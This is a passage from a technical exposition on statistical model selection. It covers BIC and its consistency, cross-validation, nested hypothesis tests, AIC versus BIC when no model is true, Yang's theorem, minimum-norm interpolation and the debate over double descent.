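3. The area under a bell curve of height 1 and variance 1/(nJ) is √(2π/(nJ)).

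The marginal likelihood is therefore about e^(L(θ̂)) × g(θ̂) × √(2π/(nJ)). With k parameters, the last factor shrinks as n^(−k/2). Taking logarithms and keeping only the terms that grow with n leaves L(θ̂) − (k/2) ln n. Multiplying by −2 gives the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2L(θ̂) + k ln n

For the coin with seven heads in ten throws, the model with a free probability has a BIC of 12.22 + 2.30 = 14.52. With a uniform prior, its exact marginal likelihood is 1/1320, and minus twice the logarithm of that is 14.37. The fair coin has a lower score of 13.86 on both measures, so it is the more probable model.

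BIC's penalty per parameter, ln n, exceeds AIC's once there are at least eight observations. BIC is consistent because this penalty grows with n, but more slowly than n itself. Adding a useless parameter improves the fit by a chi-square amount whose distribution does not change with n, so the chance that the improvement exceeds ln n goes to zero. Adding a parameter with a real effect of fixed size improves the fit by an amount proportional to n, which eventually exceeds ln n. Shao proves that any penalty λ per coefficient is consistent if λ goes to infinity, λ/n goes to zero and the candidate models include a true model of fixed size.

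The penalty can grow much more slowly than ln n. *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015) reports Hannan and Quinn's result that a multiple of ln ln n is the smallest penalty with the stronger guarantee that the selected order eventually equals the true one and stays there. The table gives the probability of keeping one useless parameter, with 2 ln ln n as the Hannan–Quinn penalty.

| Observations | AIC | Hannan–Quinn | BIC |
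|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.7% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 15.7% | 3.5% | 0.24% |
| 1,000,000 | 15.7% | 2.2% | 0.02% |

BIC can also be read as a description length. Encoding the data takes −L(θ̂) units given the fitted parameters, plus the units needed to encode the parameters themselves. The data determine each parameter only to within about 1/√n, and writing it to that precision takes (1/2) ln n units, so the total is half of BIC.

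A third route to the same penalty uses prediction. *Model Selection by Sequentially Normalized Least Squares* defines the predictive least squares criterion, which adds up the squared errors from predicting each response with a fit to the earlier ones only. Estimating each coefficient adds about σ²/t to the error at observation t, which sums to about σ² ln n over n observations.

### BIC in the running example

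With 100 observations, BIC's penalty is 4.6 per coefficient, and it selects D = 3.

| D | n = 100: expected RSS + D ln n | New-data sum | n = 1000: expected RSS + D ln n | New-data sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 117.7 | 112.5 | 1116.8 | 1107 |
| 3 | 112.3 | 104.5 | 1032.7 | 1018 |
| 4 | 114.4 | 104 | 1023.6 | 1004 |
| 5 | 118.0 | 105 | 1029.5 | 1005 |

BIC thus usually misses a real effect, ranking model 4 above model 3 in 18% of samples, compared with 43% for Cp. But leaving the effect out adds only 0.5 to the expected new-data sum.

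With ten times the data, every squared signal component is ten times larger, so the fourth rises from 1.5 to 15, while BIC's penalty rises only to 6.9. BIC then selects D = 4 on the expected values, and it selects model 4 over model 3 in 89% of samples. An analyst who concluded from the first result that the fourth effect does not exist would have been wrong.

The simulated movements show the same pattern. BIC recovered the true depth of memory in 78% of them and chose too shallow a depth in the rest, where the dependence on the most distant remembered step was too weak to detect.

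### Why cross-validation can be inconsistent

Held-out data can also fail to distinguish the true model from one that adds a useless regressor. Lei explains that both models' parameter estimates have errors of order 1/√n, so their risks are nearly equal, and a test set of comparable size is too noisy to tell them apart.

A single useless regressor with entries +1 and −1 allows an exact calculation. Suppose the true model predicts zero, the noise is normal, and the analyst fits on n₁ observations and tests on n₂.

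1. The fitted coefficient is pure noise, with standard deviation σ/√n₁.
2. Its average squared value is what the useless regressor adds to the risk.
3. On the held-out data, the coefficient appears to help if the noise there happens to line up with it by more than half its size. That alignment has standard deviation σ/√n₂.
4. The ratio of two independent normal variables has a Cauchy distribution, which gives P(larger model wins) = arctan(2√(n₁/n₂))/π.

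Only the ratio n₁/n₂ matters, so collecting more data and splitting it in the same proportions does not help. K-fold cross-validation selects the larger model when an F-distributed variable with 1 and K − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds (2K − 1)/(K − 1).

| Method | Probability that the useless regressor wins |
|---|---|
| Hold out 20% | 42% |
| Hold out 50% | 35% |
| Hold out 90% | 19% |
| Hold out 99% | 6% |
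| 5-fold | 21% |
| 10-fold | 18% |
| Leave-one-out, large n | 16% |

Shao's remedy is to hold out d observations at a time, where d/n tends to one, and average over many splits. The fitting part must still grow without limit, or the method would miss real effects. The remedy works because, averaged over all possible splits, the comparison in the last calculation becomes a penalty of σ²(1 + n/n₁) per coefficient, where n₁ is the number of observations used for fitting. Leave-one-out fits on almost all the data and has a penalty of 2σ², the same as Cp's. Fitting on half the data gives 3σ², so *Memory in biological Lévy walks* is too broad in claiming that any fixed fitting share is equivalent to AIC. To match BIC's penalty, an analyst would fit on about 28 of 100 observations, 169 of 1000 or 78,000 of a million.

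Fitting on so little data is a drawback for other purposes. Lei describes a remedy that keeps ordinary K-fold cross-validation but uses confidence intervals to find the set of models that cannot be distinguished from the best, then selects the smallest model in that set. Larger models that contain the truth have only slightly higher risk than the true model, so the true model usually stays in the set even when one of them has the lowest cross-validation score. Models that omit a real effect have risk that is higher by a fixed amount, so they are excluded once the sample is large enough. Lei reports that this method selects consistently in classical regression problems where plain K-fold cross-validation does not.

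The drawback is more underfitting in small samples. Suppose two models differ by one regressor, and let z² be the fall in RSS from adding it, divided by σ². The leave-one-out scores differ by about z² − 2, and the standard error of that difference is about 2|z|. With a one-sided 95% interval, the smaller model stays in the set unless z² exceeds about 14.5, whereas BIC's threshold for adding the regressor is 4.6 at n = 100. In the running example, this comparison selects the third regressor in only about 21% of samples, although its squared signal component is 9.

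Lei also describes a sequential version, which tests models fitted to the earlier observations on each new one. It resembles leave-one-out but can be consistent if the fits are stable enough.

### Testing each drop in training error

An older approach treats every step in a nested family as a hypothesis test. To decide whether regressor D + 1 has an effect, the F test compares the fall in RSS with the remaining noise:

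F = [RSS(D) − RSS(D + 1)] / [RSS(D + 1)/(n − D − 1)]

The likelihood-ratio test does the same for maximum likelihood, using Wilks's chi-square approximation. For two models that differ by one parameter, choosing by AIC is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test at the 15.7% level, and choosing by BIC is equivalent to one whose level falls as n grows.

In the four-point polynomial example, the F statistic for the straight line against the constant is 11.6. With only two degrees of freedom left for the noise, the p-value is 0.077. A test at the 5% level therefore keeps the constant, but Cp and leave-one-out both selected the line.

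The order of testing matters in a long family of nested models. An analyst who starts from the smallest model and stops at the first failed test will miss an effect that comes after a useless regressor. Starting from the largest model and removing regressors until one passes avoids this, but any useless regressor could then pass by chance. With the 96 useless regressors of the running example and a 5% significance level, the probability that at least one passes is over 99%.

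Hajiani and Seyfe propose a general version of the second approach, called nested empirical risk. It relies on the lowest achievable risk no longer falling after model K, the first that contains the best predictor in the family. The rule selects the largest k for which training error falls by at least γₖ from model k − 1 to model k, or the first model if there is no such k. The threshold γₖ shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

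Their first theorem says that suitable thresholds exist whenever the average losses in each model converge to the risks uniformly over the model. For any chosen δ and a large enough sample, the fall at K exceeds its threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. Each fall after K stays below its own threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. The selected model is right if the test at K passes and all L − K later tests fail, where L is the number of models. By the union bound,

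P(K̂ = K) ≥ 1 − (L − K + 1)δ

With K = 4 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is 65% for a family of L = 10 models. There is no guarantee once L reaches 1/δ + K − 1, which is 23 here. Hajiani and Seyfe suggest setting a maximum order beforehand. The rule is consistent for a fixed number of models, because the analyst can let δ go to zero slowly as n grows.

The theorem does not specify how large the sample must be. In least squares with known variance, a regressor with a real effect of fixed size lowers the training error by an amount that does not shrink with n, while a useless regressor lowers it by σ²/n on average. Any threshold that goes to zero more slowly than 1/n therefore separates the two once n is large enough. For L = 100 and K = 4, a guarantee of 95% requires δ = 0.0005, which means a threshold of about 12σ²/n. With 100 observations, the third regressor passes this threshold in about a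 third of samples, and the fourth almost never does.

Testing each fall separately also protects less against useless regressors than a cumulative penalty does. In the running example, if the threshold for each fall were BIC's 4.6σ²/n, at least one useless regressor would pass in about 95% of samples. Minimising BIC itself selects too large a model in only about 4%, because a large chance fall far down the list must also offset the penalties on all the useless regressors before it.

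Hajiani and Seyfe also describe a version that chooses the order in which to add parameters. At each step it adds the parameter that most reduces the training error, and it stops when the best candidate fails the test. They report that on synthetic regressions it was more accurate than two standard methods of ordering regressors that were given the true number of regressors.

Under their theorem for this version, the procedure selects the smallest model that contains the best predictor with probability at least 1 − Lδ. That conclusion can fail when parameters help only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1, and the candidates are parity functions. Each bit alone predicts the label no better than a coin flip, so the procedure will usually stop before trying both, even though together they predict the label perfectly. This cannot happen in linear regression,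 except through noise, because if a combination of regressors lowers the risk, some single regressor does too.

### When no model in the family is true

Consistency is defined only if one of the models is true. Burnham and Anderson (2004) argue in *Multimodel Inference* that models only approximate reality. They say that effects taper off in most real data, so a larger sample justifies a larger model because it reveals smaller effects.

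An example with tapering effects shows what this means for BIC. The squared signal component of regressor j is n/j², and σ² = 1. For each criterion, the table gives the order that minimises its expected value and the resulting excess error, which is the expected squared distance between fit and signal, summed over the observations.

| Observations | AIC's order | Excess error | BIC's order | Excess error |
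|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 18.5 | 5 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 198.5 | 34 | 322.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1000 | 1998 | 279 | 3856 |

AIC picks the best available order at each sample size. BIC's excess error is 1.2 times AIC's at the smallest sample size and 1.9 times AIC's at a million observations, and the ratio grows slowly without limit.

Shibata (1980), in *Asymptotically Efficient Selection of the Order of the Model for Estimating Parameters*, proved a general result of this kind for autoregressions of infinite order. He found a lower limit on the prediction error of any rule that selects the order of the fitted model from the data. Minimising (n + 2k)σ̂²ₖ, where σ̂²ₖ is the fitted noise variance at order k, reaches this limit as the series length n grows. When k is much smaller than n, this criterion ranks the orders almost as AIC does. Shibata's result concerns prediction of an independent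 copy of the series, but forecasters normally want to predict future values of the series they have observed. Ing and Wei study that problem in *Order Selection for Same-Realization Predictions in Autoregressive Processes*.

BIC can predict badly even when one of the models is true, if that model's number of parameters grows with the sample size. Shao's example compares a single mean for all observations with a separate mean for each of k groups of r observations. Take 1000 groups of five, and let the true group means vary with variance τ². Separate means predict better once τ² exceeds σ²/5. But BIC's penalty per parameter is ln 5000, about 8.5, so it chooses separate means only when τ² exceeds about 1.5σ². At τ² = σ², the common mean has about five times the excess error of the separate means. If the number of groups stayed fixed while the groups grew, BIC would find the true model and AIC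 might not.

Defenders of BIC can answer that a finite model may still be a good description. Liu and Yang (2011), in *Parametric or nonparametric?*, quote the statistician David Cox, who thought it "does not seem helpful just to say that all models are wrong". An infinite list of tapering effects is a simplification too, so Liu and Yang see no strong reason to accept it and reject a finite model.

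Burnham and Anderson also reject the view that the dispute is between Bayesians and their opponents, because AIC has a Bayesian derivation. It follows from Schwarz's argument if a model with k parameters gets a prior weight proportional to n^(k/2)e^(−k) instead of an equal one. The factor n^(k/2) cancels BIC's penalty, leaving e^(L(θ̂) − k), which ranks the models exactly as AIC does. This prior favours larger models more strongly as the sample grows. Each extra parameter multiplies a model's prior weight by 3.7 with 100 observations and by 37 with 10,000. This is strange if a prior is a belief about nature, which does not depend on the sample size, but it is reasonable if, as in Burnham and Anderson's view, the question is which model the data can support.

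### Findley's counterexamples to parsimony

Many analysts prefer the smaller of two models that fit equally well. Findley (1991), in *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC*, shows that this preference can worsen prediction when neither model is true. His nested example has responses

y_t = (a/2)/√t + e_t

with standard normal noise e_t and a² > 1. The small model predicts zero at every time, and the large one predicts a constant that the analyst estimates. The true mean fades towards zero, so the two models fit equally well in the limit. But √n times the sample mean has a normal distribution with mean a and variance 1, whatever the size of n. The squared signal component of the constant therefore stays at a². Omitting the constant costs a², and estimating it costs 1, so the larger model always predicts better in large samples.

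For a² = 4, AIC includes the constant in 72% of samples at any large n. BIC includes it in 44% of samples at n = 100, 15% at n = 10,000 and 4% at n = 1,000,000, so it becomes more likely to choose the worse model as n grows. When a² is just above 1, AIC includes the constant in only about 35% of samples. Findley gives 45%, which does not match the normal distribution he uses in his derivation.

The second example compares autoregressions that are not nested. Findley used series of order six whose last three values, in the limit, don't help predict the next one, individually or together. One model uses one of these three lags and the other uses the remaining two. The prediction error added by estimating a coefficient depends on the lag. In one case it was 26.3 for the single lag and 2.9 and 2.4 for the other two, so the model with one coefficient predicts worse and overfits more than the model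 with two. Among 1000 randomly chosen series, 577 allowed a comparison of this kind.

In this case, BIC selects the worse model with probability tending to one, while AIC selects the better one in only 17% of large samples. The example is an argument against counting coefficients, whichever criterion is used. The nested example favours AIC, but it depends on an effect that weakens at exactly the rate at which data accumulate. A defender of BIC can fairly doubt that many real effects behave this way.

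Findley leaves open that BIC is useful, but argues that if it works well in practice, the explanation should not depend on one of the models being true. He also shows that for two fixed models, the criteria can disagree in large samples only if the difference in log-likelihood stays bounded. If one model fits better in the limit, its log-likelihood advantage grows in proportion to n, so both criteria select it.

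### Yang's theorem

AIC is minimax-rate optimal for estimating a regression function, which means that its worst-case risk shrinks as fast as that of any method. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no consistent rule has this property. A rule that finds the true model when there is one, given enough data, therefore cannot also predict as well as AIC in the worst case.

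Let S be the squared signal component of a single coefficient, with noise variance 1. Omitting the coefficient adds S to the expected squared error, and including it adds 1.

1. If the rule is consistent, the probability p of including the coefficient when S = 0 goes to zero as n grows.
2. An effect with a fixed S is too weak for the data to tell it reliably from no effect. The likelihood ratio between the two cases is e^(√S z − S/2), where z is the standardised response along the regressor.
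3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the probability of including the coefficient when its squared component is S is at most e^(S/2)√p. This also goes to zero.
4. The rule therefore omits the coefficient almost always in large samples and pays about S. Since S can be any number, the worst-case cost has no limit, while always including the coefficient would cost 1.

For AIC and BIC, the expected squared error from deciding whether to keep one coefficient can be calculated exactly. The next table gives it in units of σ².

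| Observations | AIC, no effect | BIC, no effect | AIC, worst case | BIC, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 2.82 |
| 1000 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 1.65 | 3.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.57 | 0.003 | 1.65 | 7.71 |

BIC is better when the effect is exactly zero, and it does worst when the effect is just too small for it to detect reliably. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) similarly proves that, for a choice between two nested mixture models, the worst-case risk of a consistent rule exceeds the lowest possible by a factor that grows without limit.

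The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all signals at once, so one reply is to exclude the signals that cause the conflict. *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (2009) identifies these parameter values and shows that consistency and the minimax property are compatible without them. For BIC and one coefficient, they are roughly the values between σ/√n and σ√(ln n/n), or between 0.01 and 0.03 for n = 10,000 and σ = 1. Excluding them is hard to justify in fields where small effects are common.

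Another reply is to keep the signal fixed as the sample grows. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) distinguishes this pointwise efficiency from minimax efficiency. A rule can be both consistent and pointwise efficient. Yang later constructed an adaptive rule that is efficient whether or not a finite model is true, and Ing did the same for autoregressions. Such a rule can still do badly at a given sample size, because the signal that causes trouble changes with n.

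One method can also give a separate output for each aim. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) builds a Bayesian prior that allows the best-predicting model to change as the sample grows. Selecting a model with this prior is consistent in typical cases where a finite model is true. For prediction, the method averages over the models instead of selecting one, and this average reaches the best minimax rate in some problems where none of the models is true.

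Liu and Yang offer a diagnostic that indicates which situation the analyst is in. It starts from a model selected by a consistent rule such as BIC and gives it the score

RSS(D) + λD ln(n)σ² − nσ² + d√n ln(n)σ²

for chosen constants λ and d. The parametricness index is the lowest score among the models with one regressor fewer, divided by the score of the selected model. It goes to infinity if a finite model is true, because removing a real effect then does great damage. If all the models are approximations, it goes to 1, because the last regressor hardly matters.

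With λ = 1 and d = 0, the expected values of the running example give an index of 1.4 at both n = 100, where BIC selects three regressors, and n = 1000, where it selects four. The index rises to 5.3 at n = 10,000 and 36 at n = 100,000. The true model has four regressors throughout, yet the index is close to 1 with 1000 observations or fewer. Liu and Yang accept this because no model stands out clearly at that sample size. They would use AIC for estimation while the index is close to 1 and switch to BIC once it is well above 1.

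## Models large enough to fit the training data exactly

In the polynomial example, the cubic passes through all four points, and so does some polynomial of every higher degree. Training error is zero for all of these models, so it can't rank them. Each model larger than the cubic also has more than one exact fit. Adding c times x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) to the cubic leaves the fit at the four points unchanged but moves the prediction at x = 4 by 24c. For any number, the quartic model therefore contains an exact fit that predicts it there.

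Statisticians call an exact fit an interpolation of the data. Interpolation became important in practice with neural networks, which can reach zero training error when they have more weights than training examples and still predict well. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, describe a 2016 experiment in which standard image networks fitted their training data exactly even when random labels replaced the real ones. The same set of functions can therefore fit signal or pure noise, and how well such a network predicts depends on which exact fit the training algorithm finds.

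### The minimum-norm fit

For least squares with more features than observations, the usual choice is the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients among all the coefficient vectors that reproduce the training responses. For example, if the only observation has response 5 and feature values 1 and 2, any coefficients a and b with a + 2b = 5 fit it exactly.

| a | b | Sum of squared coefficients | Prediction for feature values 2 and 1 |
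|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The last row is the minimum-norm fit. Two common procedures lead to it without the analyst aiming for it. Ridge regression gives the coefficients (1, 2) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ), which approach (1, 2) as the penalty λ goes to zero. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the coefficients in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Here that direction is always along (1, 2), so gradient descent started from (0, 0) stops at (1, 2). With n observations, gradient descent from zero can reach only weighted sums of the n rows of feature values, and the minimum-norm fit is the only exact fit of this form.

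Adding a feature cannot raise the smallest norm among exact fits, just as it cannot raise training error, because the old fit is still available with a coefficient of zero on the new feature. If the analyst adds a third feature with the value 2, the smallest sum of squared coefficients falls from 5 to 25/9, or about 2.8. An analyst who broke the tie in training error by choosing the smallest norm would again choose the largest model.

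### Why the error peaks near D = n

A case with one observation shows how the number of features D affects the error. Let the response be pure noise ε with variance σ², and let the features be independent standard normal variables. The minimum-norm coefficients are the feature values multiplied by ε/S, where S is the sum of the squared feature values, so their squares add up to ε²/S. At a new input each feature has a mean square of 1, so the squared prediction, which ought to be zero, also averages ε²/S. S has a chi-square distribution with D degrees of freedom, and the mean of 1/S is 1/(D − 2). The expected error is therefore

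σ²/(D − 2) for D ≥ 3

and infinite for one or two features. With one feature, a value close to zero forces a huge coefficient, which then multiplies an ordinary value at the new input. With fifty features, it is very unlikely that all the values are close to zero at once.

The same thing happens with n observations. As D approaches n, some combination of the features hardly varies in the training data, and the fit needs a very large coefficient on it to match the noise. For independent normal features, the noise adds this much to the error at a new input:

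σ²D/(n − D − 1) for D up to n − 2

σ²n/(D − n − 1) for D from n + 2

Patil and colleagues give the first formula. Exchanging the roles of observations and features in it gives the second, which reduces to the result above when n = 1. The expected error is infinite between the two ranges. The table uses n = 100 and σ² = 1. Its last column shows the error that the noise adds at the training inputs, which is σ²D/n up to D = n.

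| Features D | Added error at new inputs | Added error at the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 98 | 98 | 0.98 |
| 102 | 100 | 1 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 1 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1000 | 0.11 | 1 |

A second effect works against large models. The minimum-norm coefficients are weighted sums of the n training rows, so they can capture on average only a fraction n/D of the signal when the D features are uncorrelated and equally variable. Hastie and colleagues find that if a small model already contains the whole signal, the lowest risk always occurs below D = n. As D grows without limit, the fit becomes no better than predicting zero.

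The result changes when a small model leaves out much of the signal. Suppose 300 independent features each carry an equal share of a signal with total variance 5, the noise variance is 1 and n = 100. Features left out of the model then act as extra noise. The table gives the expected error at a new input, beyond the unavoidable noise variance of 1, for the unpenalised fit and for ridge regression with the best possible λ. The ridge errors come from a large-sample formula.

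| Features D | Least squares, or minimum norm beyond 100 | Ridge, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 9.4 | 4.8 |
| 90 | 48.5 | 4.7 |
| 100 | infinite | 4.6 |
| 110 | 49.6 | 4.6 |
| 150 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 300 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

The best unpenalised fit with fewer than 100 features uses none, and the exact fit with all 300 does better still. If the first few features carried more signal, the error would fall at first, then rise to the peak and fall again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019, but Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, trace observations of it to 1991.

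The ridge column has no peak. Hastie and colleagues prove that when the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, well-tuned ridge regression predicts better than the minimum-norm fit at every ratio of D to n. The peak therefore comes from fitting without a penalty. They also describe a case where the features are all noisy readings of a few underlying variables. Each new feature then adds information about those variables, so the error keeps falling as D grows, and far beyond D = n the best λ goes to zero, making the penalty unnecessary.

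### An experiment with 300 features

Patil and colleagues simulated a regression in which no linear model is exactly right. Each observation had 300 features, with a correlation of 0.25 between neighbours. The response was the sum of a linear function of the features, a term that depended on their squared values, and noise with variance 0.16. The linear part had about six times the variance of the noise. They sorted the features by the size of their true coefficients and fitted nested models with 1 to 300 features to 100 observations, using minimum-norm fits beyond 100 features. They repeated this 500 times and measured the error on 1000 new observations each time.

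The error on new data showed double descent, and the best predictor was an exact fit with more than 100 features. The most useful features came first, an ordering that should favour small models and that no analyst could arrange without knowing the truth. The result is more convincing because a model with D > n still predicted best despite this ordering. However, the evidence comes from one simulated source of data with a strong signal.

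### Errors at the training inputs and at new inputs

The classical formulas for optimism concern new responses at the training inputs. Curth (2024) points out in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* that a second descent is impossible in this setting, because every exact fit predicts the old responses. Its expected squared error on new responses is therefore 2σ², however many parameters it has.

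Curth simulated a regression with 100 observations and noise variance 1/4, in which the first 50 features had a real effect and the rest had none. The error at new inputs showed double descent, while the error at the training inputs followed the familiar U shape up to D = 100 and could not fall again. She argues that statisticians did not notice double descent earlier because much of their theory was about the training inputs. Error at the training inputs matters when an experimenter will use the same doses again. When predicting house prices, the next house is a new input, so the error at new inputs is the one to estimate.

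Testing at new inputs instead of the training inputs affects small models too. Curth predicted responses by averaging those of the k nearest of 100 training points with five features. With no noise to overfit, k = 1 is perfect at the training inputs, but the error at new inputs followed a U-shaped curve in k and was lowest at a moderate k. Averaging several neighbours can match a new point better than copying the nearest one.

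### Why classical penalties cannot rank exact fits

Every exact fit has n classical degrees of freedom. Cp computed with these degrees of freedom therefore gives all of them the same score, 0 + 2σ²n, so, like training error, it can't be used to rank them.

Penalizing the number of coefficients instead is worse. With a penalty of 2σ² per coefficient, the smallest model that fits the data exactly scores best among the exact fits. In the table with 300 features, that is the model with D = 100, whose expected error is infinite.

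### Degrees of freedom at new inputs

Patil and colleagues replace the classical measure with one based on error at new inputs. Their yardstick is ordinary least squares with d normal features in a correctly specified linear model. Its training error is σ²d/n below the noise variance on average, and its error at new inputs is σ²d/(n − d − 1) above it. The optimism at new inputs is therefore

σ² × [d/n + d/(n − d − 1)]

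As with the classical measure, the degrees of freedom of any other fitting rule are the value of d for which least squares has the same optimism. Optimism here means the gap between training error and error at new inputs. This value of d lies between 0 and n − 1. One version of the measure uses the actual data, and another uses pure noise. The second version leaves out errors caused by missing part of the signal.

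The noise version is easy to work out for minimum-norm fits with independent normal features. Training error is zero, so the gap is σ²[1 + n/(D − n − 1)]. With n = 100, solving for d gives these values:

| Features D | Degrees of freedom at new inputs |
|---|---|
| 110 | 91 |
| 200 | 58 |
| 300 | 50 |
| 1000 | 41 |

By this measure, the fit with 300 features is about as prone to overfitting as ordinary least squares with 50, but the two do not predict equally well. On pure noise, the 50-feature fit has a training error of 0.5 and an error of 2.02 at new inputs, while the 300-feature fit has errors of 0 and 1.50. The gap between training error and error at new inputs is nearly the same for both because the 300-feature fit is lower on each. An exact fit has no training error, so its gap is its whole error at new inputs, which is at least σ². With 100 observations, the measure therefore cannot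 fall much below 38 for any exact fit, even one that predicts new cases as well as the noise allows.

In the experiment with 300 features, the noise version rose until D = 100 and then fell, and the best predictor had fairly few degrees of freedom. Patil and colleagues found the same in a forest of regression trees, where adding leaves to one tree raised the measure until the tree fitted the data exactly, and averaging more trees then lowered it.

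The measure has limited use for choosing a model. Computing it requires an estimate of the error at new inputs, for example from cross-validation, and the analyst could simply pick the model with the lowest estimated error. A lower value also does not always mean better prediction. In a simulation where the true relation was linear, tuned ridge regression predicted best but used many more degrees of freedom than tuned nearest neighbours.

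### Optimism that depends on the signal

At fixed inputs, the optimism of least squares does not depend on whether the model is correct, but with random inputs it does. Luo and Zhu (2025), in *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models*, show that for large n the expected optimism of least squares is about

(2/n) × E[(y − b·x)² × q(x)]

where b·x is the best linear predictor and q(x) measures how far the input x lies from the origin, relative to the usual spread of the inputs. The average of q(x) is D. If the linear model is correct, the first factor is just squared noise and the formula reduces to the classical 2σ²D/n. If the model is wrong, its errors count most heavily at unusual inputs.

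The effect can be large. Suppose x is standard normal, y is x² plus noise of variance 1, and the model is a line through the origin. The best slope is zero, so the model's error is x² plus the noise. The expected value of x² times the squared error is then E[x⁶] + E[x²] = 15 + 1 = 16. The single coefficient therefore produces as much optimism as sixteen coefficients would in a correctly specified model, but Cp corrects for only one.

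Luo and Zhu also conclude that optimism can be negative under ridge regression, but for a fixed λ its average over samples cannot be. If two independent samples are each fitted with the same λ, the first sample's own fit has a penalised total (training error plus penalty) on that sample no higher than the other fit has there. The two penalties are equal on average and cancel, so the average training error is at most the average error on new data. The negative term in Luo and Zhu's expansion is the penalty itself, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which does not belong in the training error.

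### Has double descent overturned the classical trade-off?

Some researchers see double descent as evidence against the classical account. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) fits polynomials of up to degree 50 by minimum norm and concludes from the error curve that classical intuitions about complexity may not apply to models with more parameters than observations. Others see double descent as an extension of the classical account. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) describes the second descent as a continuation of the textbook U-shaped curve. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, error still splits into bias and variance, and only the assumption that variance keeps rising with the number of parameters fails.

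In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that the second descent appears because the horizontal axis combines two ways of adding parameters. They repeated the experiments of Belkin's group on trees, boosting and regression, using 10,000 images of handwritten digits. In the tree experiment, the number of parameters first grew by adding leaves to one tree, until it fitted the data exactly and could grow no further, and then by averaging more trees. Adding leaves to a fixed number of trees made the error follow a U or an L, while adding trees with a fixed number of leaves made it fall and level off. The second descent began wherever the experimenters switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moved the peak or removed it.

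For regression, the switch is hidden in the minimum-norm fit. Curth and colleagues prove that this fit is the same as ordinary least squares on n combinations of the features, computed without using the responses. Beyond D = n, extra features improve those combinations but add no fitted coefficients. By using fewer combinations than observations, they produced second descents in models that never fitted the data exactly. They also produced curves with several peaks. When they plotted the error against a measure of how much noise affects predictions at new inputs, the curves became U-shaped again. *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025) tested the idea on tuberculosis genomes and found a second descent only when tree size and the number of trees increased along a single axis.

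Allerbo and Schön object that such measures rule out double descent by construction, because they are defined in terms of the error they are supposed to explain. This is true among exact fits for the version that Patil and colleagues compute on the actual data. Training error is zero for these fits, so the gap between training error and error at new inputs equals the error at new inputs, and the degrees of freedom always rise and fall with it.

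For models with fixed features, Allerbo and Schön's alternative does not use the responses. They take pairs of different inputs, compute the squared cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors, and subtract the average from one. The complexity is zero if all the feature vectors are parallel and close to one if they are nearly orthogonal, in which case the model can treat each input separately. A neural network's features change during training, so they average the measure over the training run, with more weight on the steps that reduced the loss most.

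On this scale, the second descent remained for regression on random features and for forests, but disappeared for neural networks and boosted trees because their complexity eventually fell as they gained parameters. Allerbo and Schön also found a flaw in the original network experiment on digits. Small networks started from the trained weights of the previous network and large ones from random weights, and the second descent began exactly where the starting weights changed. But on another image dataset, where they started every network from random weights, the error still showed a second descent when plotted against the number of hidden units.

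For least squares, the two sides agree on the curves and disagree mainly about what to call complexity. The classical formulas for the training inputs remain correct, as does the split into approximation and estimation error. But error on new data need not keep rising once D passes some best value, so any penalty that keeps counting coefficients beyond D = n fails. The argument about axes explains why the curve bends where it does, but it gives no new way to choose between two exact fits, because an analyst can't tell from either alternative measure which fit has the lower error without estimating that error.

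### Cross-validation beyond D = n

Cross-validation still works for exact fits because it never relies on training error. The shortcut for leave-one-out, which divides each residual by one minus its leverage, gives zero divided by zero. For ridge regression, though, both numbers shrink in proportion to λ as λ goes to zero, so their ratio has a limit. Let K be the table of dot products between the observations' rows of features. The leave-one-out error of the minimum-norm fit for observation i is

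(K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

Suppose two observations have features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both with response 3. Fitting the second alone gives the coefficients (0, 1.5, 1.5), which predict 1.5 for the first, an error of 1.5. The leave-one-out formula gives the same error, 1 / (2/3) = 1.5. Hastie and colleagues use such a shortcut, and they prove that choosing λ by leave-one-out is as good as knowing the best λ when n and D are large.

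Cross-validation can give misleading error estimates near the peak, because each fit uses fewer observations and the peak moves with the sample size. Five-fold cross-validation with 100 observations fits on 80, so its error peaks at D = 80. In the pure-noise case with σ² = 1, its estimate of the error added by noise at D = 100 is about 4.2, but the fit on all the data has infinite expected error. Far from the peak the difference is small. At D = 300, noise adds 0.37 with 80 observations and 0.50 with 100. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits on 99 observations, so it moves the peak only to D = 99.

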